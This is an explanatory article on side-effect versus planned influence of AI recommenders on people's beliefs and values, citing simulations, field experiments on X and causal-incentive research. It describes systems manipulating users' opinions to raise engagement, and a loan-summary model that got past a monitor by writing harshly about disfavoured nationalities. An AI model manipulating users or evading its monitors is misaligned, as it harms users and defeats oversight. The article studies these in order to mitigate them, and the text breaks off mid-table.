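# Side-effect and planned influence of AI systems on human values and beliefs

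## Two ways an AI system can change what people think and want

AI systems that choose what people read, or that hold conversations with them, can change some of those people's opinions and tastes in two ways. Side-effect influence is a change that a system causes but that plays no part in why the system acts as it does. Planned influence is a change that a system brings about because the change raises its objective, the quantity that its developers train or tell it to maximise, such as clicks, watch time or user ratings. Planned influence includes cases in which nobody at the company wanted the change, and cases in which the system does nothing that resembles human planning.

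Suppose a news feed can show either general news or partisan posts about housing to a woman with mild views on rent control. In the first case, its developers trained it to maximise the chance that she clicks on the next post. A rent strike is under way that spring and the partisan posts have vivid headlines, so she clicks on four in ten of them, compared with three in ten of the general items. The feed therefore shows her many partisan posts, and by autumn they have made her a committed partisan. But the feed did not take her later opinion into account when it selected the posts, and it would have shown her the same ones if they had left her views unchanged.

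Now suppose there is no strike, and the developers trained the feed to maximize her total clicks over a long period. She finds the partisan posts dull and clicks on two in ten of them, compared with three in ten of the general items. After she has seen about a hundred partisan posts, her views harden, and she starts clicking on six in ten. A feed trained on total clicks can learn to show her the dull posts, losing clicks over the first hundred and making up the loss later. She ends up with the same opinion as in the earlier example, but here the early posts increase her total clicks only if they change her views.

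Micah Carroll, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, drew this distinction in a comment on Nora Ammann's LessWrong post *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. Ammann had argued that firms with the power to steer their users will tend to make them easier to predict, because predictable users are profitable, and she pointed to feeds that make tastes more alike. Carroll objected that most recommenders just pick the item most likely to get immediate engagement, which often does little for predictability. Clickbait, for example, may get the click but make the user's later behaviour harder to predict. He classed the growing sameness of tastes among "accidental influence side effects". Optimising for the next click often makes tastes more alike even though the system isn't optimising for that, much as the arrival of television changed how people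 make and consume information.

He contrasted these with "incentivized influence effects", where the optimisation itself favours changing people in ways that raise the objective. He thinks most people's concern about AI and human values comes from this kind. He argued that it can arise even when the designers are entirely benevolent, because nobody knows how to fully specify which changes to a person's values are legitimate. Ammann largely agreed, adding that which label applies depends on where one draws the boundary around the optimiser.

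### How far ahead the objective reaches

The two feeds in the example differ only in the period over which their developers score them. Developers optimise a myopic system only for the immediate result of each output, such as the next click. Long-horizon optimisation means training a system for its total score over many steps, so changing the person now can raise the score from later steps.

The usual method for long-horizon training is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earned more reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply this to a feed. The "state" is mostly a record of the user's recent clicks, the action is the post or bundle of posts shown, and the reward is some measure of engagement. A discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. If the reward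 at step t is rₜ, the feed maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. When γ = 0, the system is myopic and only the next click counts.

With the invented click rates above and an endless stream of posts, showing general news is worth 0.3/(1 − γ), and the detour through a hundred dull posts is worth (0.2 + 0.4γ¹⁰⁰)/(1 − γ). The detour is worth more when γ¹⁰⁰ exceeds 0.25, which happens when γ is above about 0.986. At a γ of 0.9, the detour is worth about 2 and general news 3. At 0.99, the detour is worth about 34.6 and general news 30. The change comes entirely from γ, a number in the training set-up that most people would take for a technical detail, since the user and the definition of a click are the same in both cases.

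A myopic system can still exert some kinds of planned influence. Provoking brief anger or curiosity can earn reward within a single step, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, think it plausible that some of the clickbait and angry content on social media spread for this reason. But a strictly myopic objective doesn't reward slow changes that reduce clicks now and increase them later.

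Myopic training does not have to produce short-sighted behaviour. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method of the same name that rewards each action for its immediate result and for how much an overseer estimates it will improve future prospects. The system learns to take steps that look useful to the overseer, but training does not favour opaque strategies, because they earn no extra approval. The foresight comes from a person who can inspect it, and training does not search for multi-step schemes by itself.

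### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Carroll and colleagues define incentives without reference to motives. By their definition, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the system's reward, or decreases its loss, during training. Such an incentive may not produce the behaviour, and Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish three stages in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's future inputs, such as its users' interests, that its own outputs cause. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner carries out the behaviour.

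Their example is a recommender whose score depends on how well it predicts clicks. If some types of user are harder to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive them away. It would have no such incentive if all users were equally predictable, or if nothing it showed could make anyone leave. Even when the incentive exists, a myopic learning algorithm can hide it, because the training signal doesn't show how today's recommendations change tomorrow's audience. If the incentive is revealed, the recommender still may not pursue it. Learning which recommendations drive people away may be too hard, there may be too little data, or another way to raise the score, such as predicting clicks better, may be more effective.

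This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. A recommender that leaves its users' opinions alone may have a hidden incentive, or a revealed one that it was too small or too briefly trained to act on. In the second case, a larger model alone could change its behaviour. Krueger and colleagues concede that experiments often cannot distinguish the two cases. They also warn that hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally, and that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. They prefer that it have neither incentive, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

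A language model can have an incentive to produce manipulative text without having an incentive to influence its readers. Novels and internet posts contain manipulative passages, and a model trained to predict text lowers its loss by imitating them. Carroll and colleagues therefore insist on examining the whole training set-up, including the data, when looking for incentives. Training on text prediction rewards the manipulative wording but not its effect on a reader, so if a reader changes her mind, the influence is a side effect under the definition used here. Once developers train the same model on readers' approval, its score also depends on how readers react.

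### Behaviour that training selected and behaviour that a model reasons out

Planned influence comes in two forms. Training may have reinforced a way of influencing people because it increased reward, so the finished system does it habitually. Or the model may infer, when choosing how to act, that changing what a particular person thinks or wants would help achieve its objective.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make nearly the same distinction for deception. A dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden once it is let out. Its owner has formed a false belief, but the dog may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude, and she would act differently with a different opponent. The owner can test the dog by looking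 visibly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining anyway, that suggests a conditioned response.

Side-effect and planned influence are hard to tell apart in AI systems. Smith and his co-authors discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model began describing disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. This could be a scheme to conceal information or just a reflex to write harshly about some groups. Because the training was so narrow, Smith and his co-authors guess it was a reflex, but they don't claim to know.

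The poker player has what is usually called "intent", a word to which Carroll and colleagues give a deliberately minimal meaning. A system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as engaging in "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour ...". They say they don't mean to imply anything about the system's theory of mind or moral status, or to excuse designers from responsibility. They use the concept to distinguish systematic patterns from accidents, such as a system taking a manipulative action once while exploring at random. They admit that researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. The definition clearly fits a model that influences someone as a result of its reasoning, but it fits a habit acquired in training only if the training counts as part of the system.

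### Cutting the link to the person

Work on identifying agents offers a reason to count it and a practical test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same shape if the pipe were wider. A thermostat doesn't adapt either if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. So the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning likewise count as agents when taken together with their training process, because the policy adapts during training and is frozen afterwards.

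For influence, the question is whether the system would behave differently if its outputs could not change people. One way to test this is to retrain the feed on simulated users whose opinions stay fixed whatever they read. The feed trained for the next click learns the same rule as before, so its influence was a side effect. The feed trained for total clicks stops serving the hundred dull posts because they no longer lead to more clicks later, which shows that its influence was planned.

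Researchers should compare the feeds' rules, meaning what each feed would show to a user with a given history, rather than the posts that actually appeared. A feed that merely follows its users will show different posts to people whose tastes have not changed, so a difference in posts proves nothing. Researchers should also decide whether to retrain the model, because a trained-in habit disappears only after retraining, while a model that reasons about its audience may change what it shows as soon as it learns that the audience cannot be influenced.

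Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, reverse the test. They suppose the outcome is guaranteed and ask whether some other action would then serve the agent just as well. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

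They tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4, instructing it to make a user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple.

The method can give misleading results. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused to when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence drawing attention to what the text was about is a likelier explanation than the one a naive reading of the test gives, which is that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Fixing an outcome by mentioning it in a prompt also changes other things, and these may be why the behaviour changes.

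Outsiders can rarely run either version on a commercial feed, because platforms keep their systems proprietary and, as Carroll and colleagues observe, have little reason to help anyone demonstrate manipulation. Much of the evidence on recommenders therefore comes from simulations.

### What changes, and whether it is harmful or hidden

So far "opinion" has stood for several things. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish states of mind about what the world is like, such as beliefs, from states about what it ought to be like, such as preferences. The woman in the example might come to believe that rents have doubled without coming to want rent control, or the reverse. People also have preferences about their own preferences, as when someone wishes she cared less about celebrity gossip. "Values" here means the more lasting preferences,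 including those a person uses to judge the rest. A log of clicks doesn't separate beliefs, preferences and values, so a feed can shift one while its developers think they are measuring another.

Whether influence is harmful is a separate question from whether it is planned. A system that orders mathematics exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. Side effects can be harmful. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment, shows ever shorter and more stimulating content, and may over time shorten its users' attention spans.

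Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline for comparison. Her initial preferences are a poor baseline, because people change anyway, often for the better. One alternative is the natural preference shift, which is how her preferences would have changed without the system. But "without the system" could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and each leads to a different conclusion about harm.

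In the same paper, covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Planned influence can be open, as when a user asks a recommender to get her interested in mathematics. The definition fits side effects awkwardly because it assumes an attempt, though a user whose tastes have drifted may be just as unaware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes much of AI's influence as benign or even beneficial, and uses "manipulate" only for changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. That description depends on what the person knows and agrees to, not on whether the change advanced anyone's objective.

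## Recommendation feeds that make tastes more alike

A feed that developers train only to get the next click can make its users' choices more alike. The system predicts clicks from records of earlier clicks, most of which are for items that are already popular. When it has little data about a user, a popular item is the safest recommendation. So the feed shows popular items more often, they collect more clicks, and the next round of training uses those clicks. Researchers call this tendency to recommend popular items popularity bias.

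Suppose a music app has 100 listeners. Half prefer a dance song and half a folk song, and each listener plays one of the two songs once a day. Fifty listeners, 25 from each camp, play whichever song is at the top of the screen, and the other fifty scroll to their favourite. On the first day the app puts the songs in random order for each listener, and by chance the dance song gets 52 plays. From then on, the app puts the song with more total plays at the top.

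| Day | Top place | Dance plays that day | Folk plays that day | Dance total | Folk total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | 52 | 48 | 52 | 48 |
| 2 | Dance | 75 | 25 | 127 | 73 |
| 3 | Dance | 75 | 25 | 202 | 98 |
| 4 | Dance | 75 | 25 | 277 | 123 |

The dance song's lead grows from 4 plays to 154, although half the listeners prefer the folk song throughout. After the first day, 25 of the dance song's 75 daily plays come from folk fans who play whichever song is on top, but the play count doesn't distinguish them from dance fans. Two listeners picked at random have about a 50% chance of playing the same song on the first day and about a 62% chance afterwards. If three of the first day's dance plays had gone to the folk song instead, the folk song would have taken the top place and kept it.

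So far only the listeners' behaviour has converged. Their tastes would converge too if hearing a song made some people like it. If one in five of the folk fans who play the dance song came to prefer it, five would have switched by the end of the second day. The app would have put the dance song on top that day whether or not anyone switched.

### Simulations of the loop

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) gives an early demonstration. It simulates communities of 100 users with fixed preferences and adds ten new items at every step. Each user picks the item with the highest score, which is its appeal to her multiplied by a weight for its place in the list. The weight for place n is n^−0.8, so an item in tenth place must be about six times as appealing as the item in first place to beat it.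 On average, users already know 98% of an item's value to them, so the recommender influences them almost entirely through the order of the list.

They compared four common kinds of recommender with one that recommends at random and an ideal one that knows each user's true preferences. The ideal one provides a baseline, since people with similar tastes should choose some of the same things. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If two people have each heard ten songs, five of them in common, their index is 5/15, or one third.

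When the researchers trained each recommender only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference later faded. When they retrained it at every step, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did. This difference kept growing, without a matching gain in how much users valued what they consumed. Recommending by overall popularity increased similarity across the whole population the most. Users who got less value from their recommendations also tended to have become more like their nearest neighbour, so the harm may fall mainly on people with unusual tastes.

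The simulation by Chaney and colleagues shows that people can end up consuming the same things while still wanting different ones. It cannot show tastes changing, because the researchers held preferences fixed. A platform that infers tastes from consumption records would have trouble telling whether people's tastes had converged or only their consumption had.

The feedback loop can narrow recommendations even when users have no tastes of their own. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, started from four real datasets of film, music and product ratings and simulated 50 rounds of recommending and retraining. In each round, every simulated user picked one item at random from a personal list of 30 and gave it a rating that was nearly always favourable. Recommendations still became concentrated on fewer items under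 almost all of the eight personalised algorithms. The average popularity of the recommended items also rose markedly faster than it would have with random recommendations.

The strength of the effect depended heavily on the algorithm. One of the most accurate algorithms showed relatively little popularity bias, although it almost never recommended the least popular items. A closely related algorithm showed a great deal of bias. The researchers also tried re-ranking the lists to give less popular items more space. On a large film dataset, this reduced the bias throughout all 50 rounds, but only when they weighted the correction heavily. It reduced it much less on a product dataset with few ratings per item. Developers can apparently weaken the feedback loop, at least where they have plenty of data.

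How much recommenders make users' tastes alike also depends on the data. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of monthly retraining with eight recommenders, starting from real Amazon purchases and from listening histories on the music site Last.fm. The simulations varied the share of choices that users took from the recommender, from none to all. On the Amazon data, going from none to all more than doubled the average similarity between users for three recommenders. With one of these, the Gini coefficient of purchases, which is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales, rose from 0.71 to 0.95. On Last.fm, similarity rose by at most about 15%, and one recommender slightly reduced it. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the sparser music data, in which 366 listeners spread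 their plays over 9,254 artists and overlap little to begin with.

An earlier paper by the same group, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), reported that the loop makes each person's purchases more varied but the population's purchases less varied. The group's newer work qualifies the finding about individuals. People who rely more on the recommender tend to end the two years with more varied consumption than people who rely on it less, but at any given level of reliance, each person's consumption narrows from month to month.

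Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the feedback loop. But it happens at about the same rate however much users rely on the recommender, which suggests that the recommender may not be the main cause. When the simulated users choose for themselves, 40% of their options are currently popular items and another 40% are items they have often chosen before. That rule could narrow consumption even without a recommender.

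### Ratings that pull people's own ratings towards them

These simulations leave out any effect of the recommendation on how much a person likes the item, but experiments with real people find one. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) review a series of these experiments, many of them their own, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. In a typical experiment, the researchers raise or lower the rating that a system predicts for a participant, show her the altered number, and ask for her own rating after she has watched or listened. On a five-star scale, moving the displayed prediction by one star moves people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars on average. The effect appears for films, television shows, songs and jokes. It also appears when people rate something they have just finished, so poor memory can't fully explain it.

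The participants might just have been repeating the number on the screen. To test whether the effect extended to decisions with money at stake, the researchers made people listen to a sample of each song, then let them buy it at a price they named. Each extra star in the displayed recommendation raised the price people would pay by almost 20%. This makes mere repetition less likely, but it doesn't establish a lasting change in taste. Adomavicius and colleagues note that most studies measured only immediate effects and few have tested whether the shift lasts a day or a month.

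The effect also seems to depend on the displayed number. When people saw a list of top recommendations without ratings, there was no discernible shift in their judgements. The experiments therefore apply more directly to a shop or film site that shows predicted stars than to a social media feed that ranks posts without showing a predicted score.

This kind of influence can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars and the system predicts four. If seeing the prediction raises her rating to 3.35, the measured error falls from 1 star to 0.65. This improvement in the score creates an incentive to shift ratings. But when developers fit a model to a fixed set of past ratings, training treats each rating as a given number to match and doesn't reward the model for having shifted it, so the shift remains a side effect.

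### Field experiments on political attitudes

Political attitudes are harder to change than ratings of jokes, and the first large experiments on feeds found no effect on them. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' algorithmic feed with a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. A related experiment during the same election changed how much people saw from sources on their own political side, and it also found no effect on these outcomes. Meta also funded the research, as Science Media Centre Spain (2025) pointed out when a later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, produced a different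 result.

For that later experiment, researchers built a browser extension that reorders the X feed as the user opens it, without the platform's cooperation. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and results. It was first released as a preprint, and *Science* published the work in 2025. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down the feeds of some participants and added them to the feeds of others. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed in their original order.

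The 1,256 people who completed the study were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. They rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People shown fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people shown more ended 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate shifts of this size with roughly three years of change in American partisan feeling. But both intervals reach almost to zero, so the true effects could be very small. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment.

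Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own feed. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from that of switching it off. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations. In the attitude rows, positive numbers mean a more conservative or pro-Kremlin answer.

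| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |

In the table, all the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. In raw numbers, about 25% of those who switched to the algorithm called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch had a significant effect on party identification or on hostility between the parties.

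These experiments measure how far attitudes moved on average, not how alike people became. The shift on X seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If the difference is real, the feed could have made conservatives more alike while moving them further from Democrats.

### Why null and positive results can both be right

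The experiment on Meta's platforms only switched the algorithm off, and switching it off on X had no effect on attitudes either. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced them to. Someone who tries the algorithmic feed might see a post by a political activist, like it and follow the account. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she still sees the activist's posts, because that feed shows the accounts she follows. So when an experiment turns the algorithm off for half of a group of long-standing users, both halves still see many of the accounts the algorithm led them to.

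Their data fit this account. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off did not unfollow them. The researchers also checked what participants' chronological feeds would have shown at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for the seven weeks than for those who had never switched.

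Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off remained. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger wish to control what one sees. Too little data is a less likely explanation for the null result, because the group that started on the algorithm was about three times as large as the other.

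An experiment could also miss a real effect on opinions if it mainly measures party loyalties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary of the study that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks, while party loyalties take far longer to change.

Re-ranking posts on X changed people's feelings towards the other party, while switching X's algorithm on or off did not. The browser extension that re-ranked posts cut exposure to hostile ones by 91% in one group. Switching on X's algorithm changed the mix of content in many ways at once, and made conservative posts only about 3 percentage points more common. Hostile posts may well affect how people feel about their opponents, even if the difference between X's two standard feeds is too small or too mixed to show it.

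### What the training signal gives credit for

In the simplest case, each training record for a next-click recommender contains a user's history, an item the feed showed her and whether she clicked it. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions match the recorded clicks. If a post on Monday makes her like similar posts more, and she clicks one on Friday, training credits the click to Friday's post and not to Monday's. The system may learn that she now likes such posts and will then show her more of them, but training does not reward it for changing her tastes.

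The simulations support this reading. Chaney and colleagues simulated users whose preferences could not change, and recommenders retrained on those users still made their behaviour more alike. A reward for changing tastes therefore cannot explain this result. In a preliminary test, the same researchers reweighted the training data to correct for the influence of earlier recommendations. Users' behaviour became less alike and they got more value from what they consumed, so the extra sameness apparently did not improve the recommendations.

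This reasoning applies only to systems whose training rewards nothing beyond the next click. Suppose developers test several versions of a feed for months and keep the one with the highest total engagement. A version that changes people's tastes in ways that raise engagement could be chosen, because the developers' selection would reward that change even though training did not. This doesn't establish whether deployed recommenders are optimised over such long periods.

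The field experiments can't show whether this influence is planned or a side effect, because they measure what a feed does to people, not why it ranks posts as it does. On X, both engagement and conservative opinions rose when people switched to the algorithmic feed. A system that optimises for immediate reactions could produce that result without being rewarded for changing opinions. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with about 2,800 in the chronological feed, and the algorithm also favoured activists over news organisations. But the same result could come from a system that had learned that people with certain opinions use X more, or from a deliberate choice by the company. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. They also cite earlier work which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing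 content in 2016, well before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers chose the order of posts in the re-ranking experiment, so the shift in feelings isn't evidence of why X ranks posts as it does, though their engagement data provide a clue. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. About a third of the political posts that participants saw before the intervention were hostile, so a feed that promotes political posts to get clicks will also promote many hostile ones. Adding or removing hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X, so there is little sign that colder feelings towards the other party benefited the platform within that week. Repost and like rates did move in the direction expected if hostility increased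 engagement, and Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study might find a small effect.

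## A causal diagram test for whether influence serves the objective

Experiments on users can show how much a feed changes people, but not whether the change helps the feed score well on its objective. When researchers know how developers train a system, they can investigate this with a causal influence diagram. The diagram is a graph of the system's decisions, the facts they affect and the objective, with arrows from causes to their direct effects.

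Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, drew a causal diagram for an agent that picks posts on a social media site and whose objective is the number of clicks over some period. The agent chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. Its choice affects the number of clicks in two ways. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what already interests them. The posts also influence the user's opinions, which then affect her clicks. The paper uses this second route to model a worry of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said of reinforcement learning in social media that the "state of the world in this case is your brain".

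The second route creates what Everitt, Carey and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive in *Agent Incentives* (2021), which is an incentive to change something as a way to increase the objective. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive over a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the objective. The user's influenced opinions lie on such a path, but her original opinions do not, because the agent cannot change them even though they affect her clicks. An older definition did not require that the decision be able to affect the variable, so it gave a chess program an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation even if the program could do nothing to cause it.

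The agent also has no instrumental control incentive over something it changes if that thing never affects the objective. If the posts kept the user up late but tiredness made no difference to her clicks, the agent would have no such incentive over her sleep.

The 2020 paper used the shorter name "control incentive", which could suggest that an agent without one leaves the variable alone. The researchers explained in a reply to Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) that they had added "instrumental" to emphasise the difference from control as a side effect. An instrumental control incentive over someone's opinions is an incentive for planned influence, but side-effect influence can occur without it.

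### Five posts about cats or pandas

Koen Holtman, a researcher who has worked on similar designs, gave a worked example in a comment on the same post. An agent chooses a sequence of five posts, and the user clicks a link to reach each one. If she doesn't click, she leaves the site. She has a 0.5 chance of clicking a link to a cat post and a 0.4 chance of clicking a link to a panda post, but reading one panda post changes her opinion of pandas so much that she is certain to click every panda link after it. The table gives the chance that she makes each click, and the total is the expected number of clicks.

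| Sequence | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Five panda posts, if her opinion did not change | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

Suppose an agent chooses what to show a user so as to maximise clicks. To define whether it gains from changing the user's opinion, Everitt and colleagues compare two quantities. The first is E[U], the expected objective under an optimal policy. The second is E[U_{X_d}], the expected objective if the agent kept to that policy but the variable X, here the user's opinion, took the value it would have had under some other decision, d. If the two differ for every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over X.

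Here X is the user's opinion of pandas, the best policy is to show five panda posts, and d is to show five cat posts. Under the best policy, E[U] is 2.00 clicks. If she saw the panda posts but kept the opinion she would have had after five cat posts, the agent would expect only 0.66 clicks. The other 1.34 come from changing her opinion. The agent doesn't need a long horizon to benefit from this change. With just two posts, showing pandas yields 0.80 expected clicks and showing cats yields 0.75.

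The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Suppose reading a panda post raised the chance of later panda clicks from 0.40 to just 0.45, rather than to 1. The panda sequence would then earn about 0.71, so the agent would choose cats and have no incentive to change her opinion, even though the arrows would be the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram must already know what causes what.

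### Removing the reward for changed opinions

The incentive requires two causal links, one from the posts to the user's opinions and one from her influenced opinions to the objective. Carey and colleagues thought designers could do little about the first link, so they proposed cutting the second by rewarding the agent for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for her actual clicks. In Holtman's example, the panda sequence then scores 0.66 and the cat sequence 0.97, so the agent shows cats. The agent still has an incentive to find posts that the user would already like, because those raise the predicted clicks.

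The prediction has to leave out the effect of earlier posts. If developers train the predictor on ordinary click records, many of the panda clicks will come from people whom earlier panda posts had won over, and the predictor will overrate pandas for everyone else. Carey and colleagues suggested either assuming that each post's clicks are independent of the other posts, or showing each person in the training data only one post. Holtman replied that the independence assumption is false in practice and that one post per person would leave very little data, probably making the recommendations much worse. He also doubted that a recommender could learn an individual's original opinions from her clicks alone. Developers would have to pool data from many users, for example by sorting them into interest groups, which makes it hard to tell the opinions users held before a series of posts from those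 they held afterward.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned the same idea into a general training method. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how the agent should be rewarded for affecting it and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Someone's political beliefs might be an example, because designers who wanted to reward the agent for giving users good beliefs may have no defensible ranking of beliefs to use. A path-specific objective instead gives the agent no credit for gains that come through the delicate part.

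To train an agent this way, designers divide the state of the world into the delicate part and the rest. They choose a default way for the agent to behave and forecast how the delicate part would develop under it. They then simulate each action the agent might take, letting the rest of the world respond while the delicate part follows the forecast, and train the agent on the resulting reward. Designers can make the forecast by simulating a default policy they trust, or by applying a rule for how people's preferences usually drift, which is one way to estimate the natural preference shift. The simplest option is to hold the delicate part fixed as it is now, as Carey and colleagues' redesign effectively does.

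Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path, and then collects the 10 points. Under the path-specific objective, every plan is scored during training as if he were still on the path, so the short route earns nothing and the agent takes the long one. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked him in by accident and then took the short route. Training had removed the reward for moving him but had not taught the agent to ignore where he was. A recommender trained this way could still adapt to a user whose tastes had changed for other reasons.

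The method requires knowledge about real users that is hard to get. Designers need a causal graph, but Farquhar and colleagues say it is often unclear how to divide reality into variables. Carroll and colleagues similarly say that people's preferences and beliefs may not have clean boundaries. Designers must also decide which parts are delicate, which is partly an ethical choice. They then need to observe those parts, which is difficult for beliefs.

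Even with a correct graph, experiments can't measure the required quantity over more than one step. Suppose a good recommendation makes a user visit more often, and the extra visits both bring clicks directly and gradually change her opinions. The objective should count the direct clicks while treating her opinions as if the extra visits had never happened. No experiment can put a real person in both conditions at once, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

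### When one change stands in for another

Armstrong and Gorman argued that removing the incentive may not change what the agent does. In their example, drawn from mobile games that try to sell expensive equipment, a matching system pairs a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive item. The new player loses, concludes that the item decided the match, and buys it. They cite a patent for this kind of system. The system's objective is the money the player spends, and it has an instrumental control incentive over how she ranks the items.

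Suppose designers apply the redesign and score each match by what she would have bought with her original ranking. This succeeds if she is choosing between a plain sword and a flashy, more expensive one that works equally well. Either opponent teaches her the same thing about fighting with swords, and with her original ranking she would buy the cheaper one.

Suppose the game has an equally flashy mace instead of the flashy sword. A player who loses to a mace both overrates maces and starts to learn how to use one. In the system's data, the inflated ranking and the new skill always appear together, so the data can't show which makes her buy the mace. A model in which the ranking causes the purchase fits the data as well as one in which the skill does, but their predictions differ in the case that the redesign depends on.

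| Player's ranking | Player's skill | In the data? | Purchase predicted if ranking gets the credit | Purchase predicted if skill gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sword | Yes | Sword | Sword |
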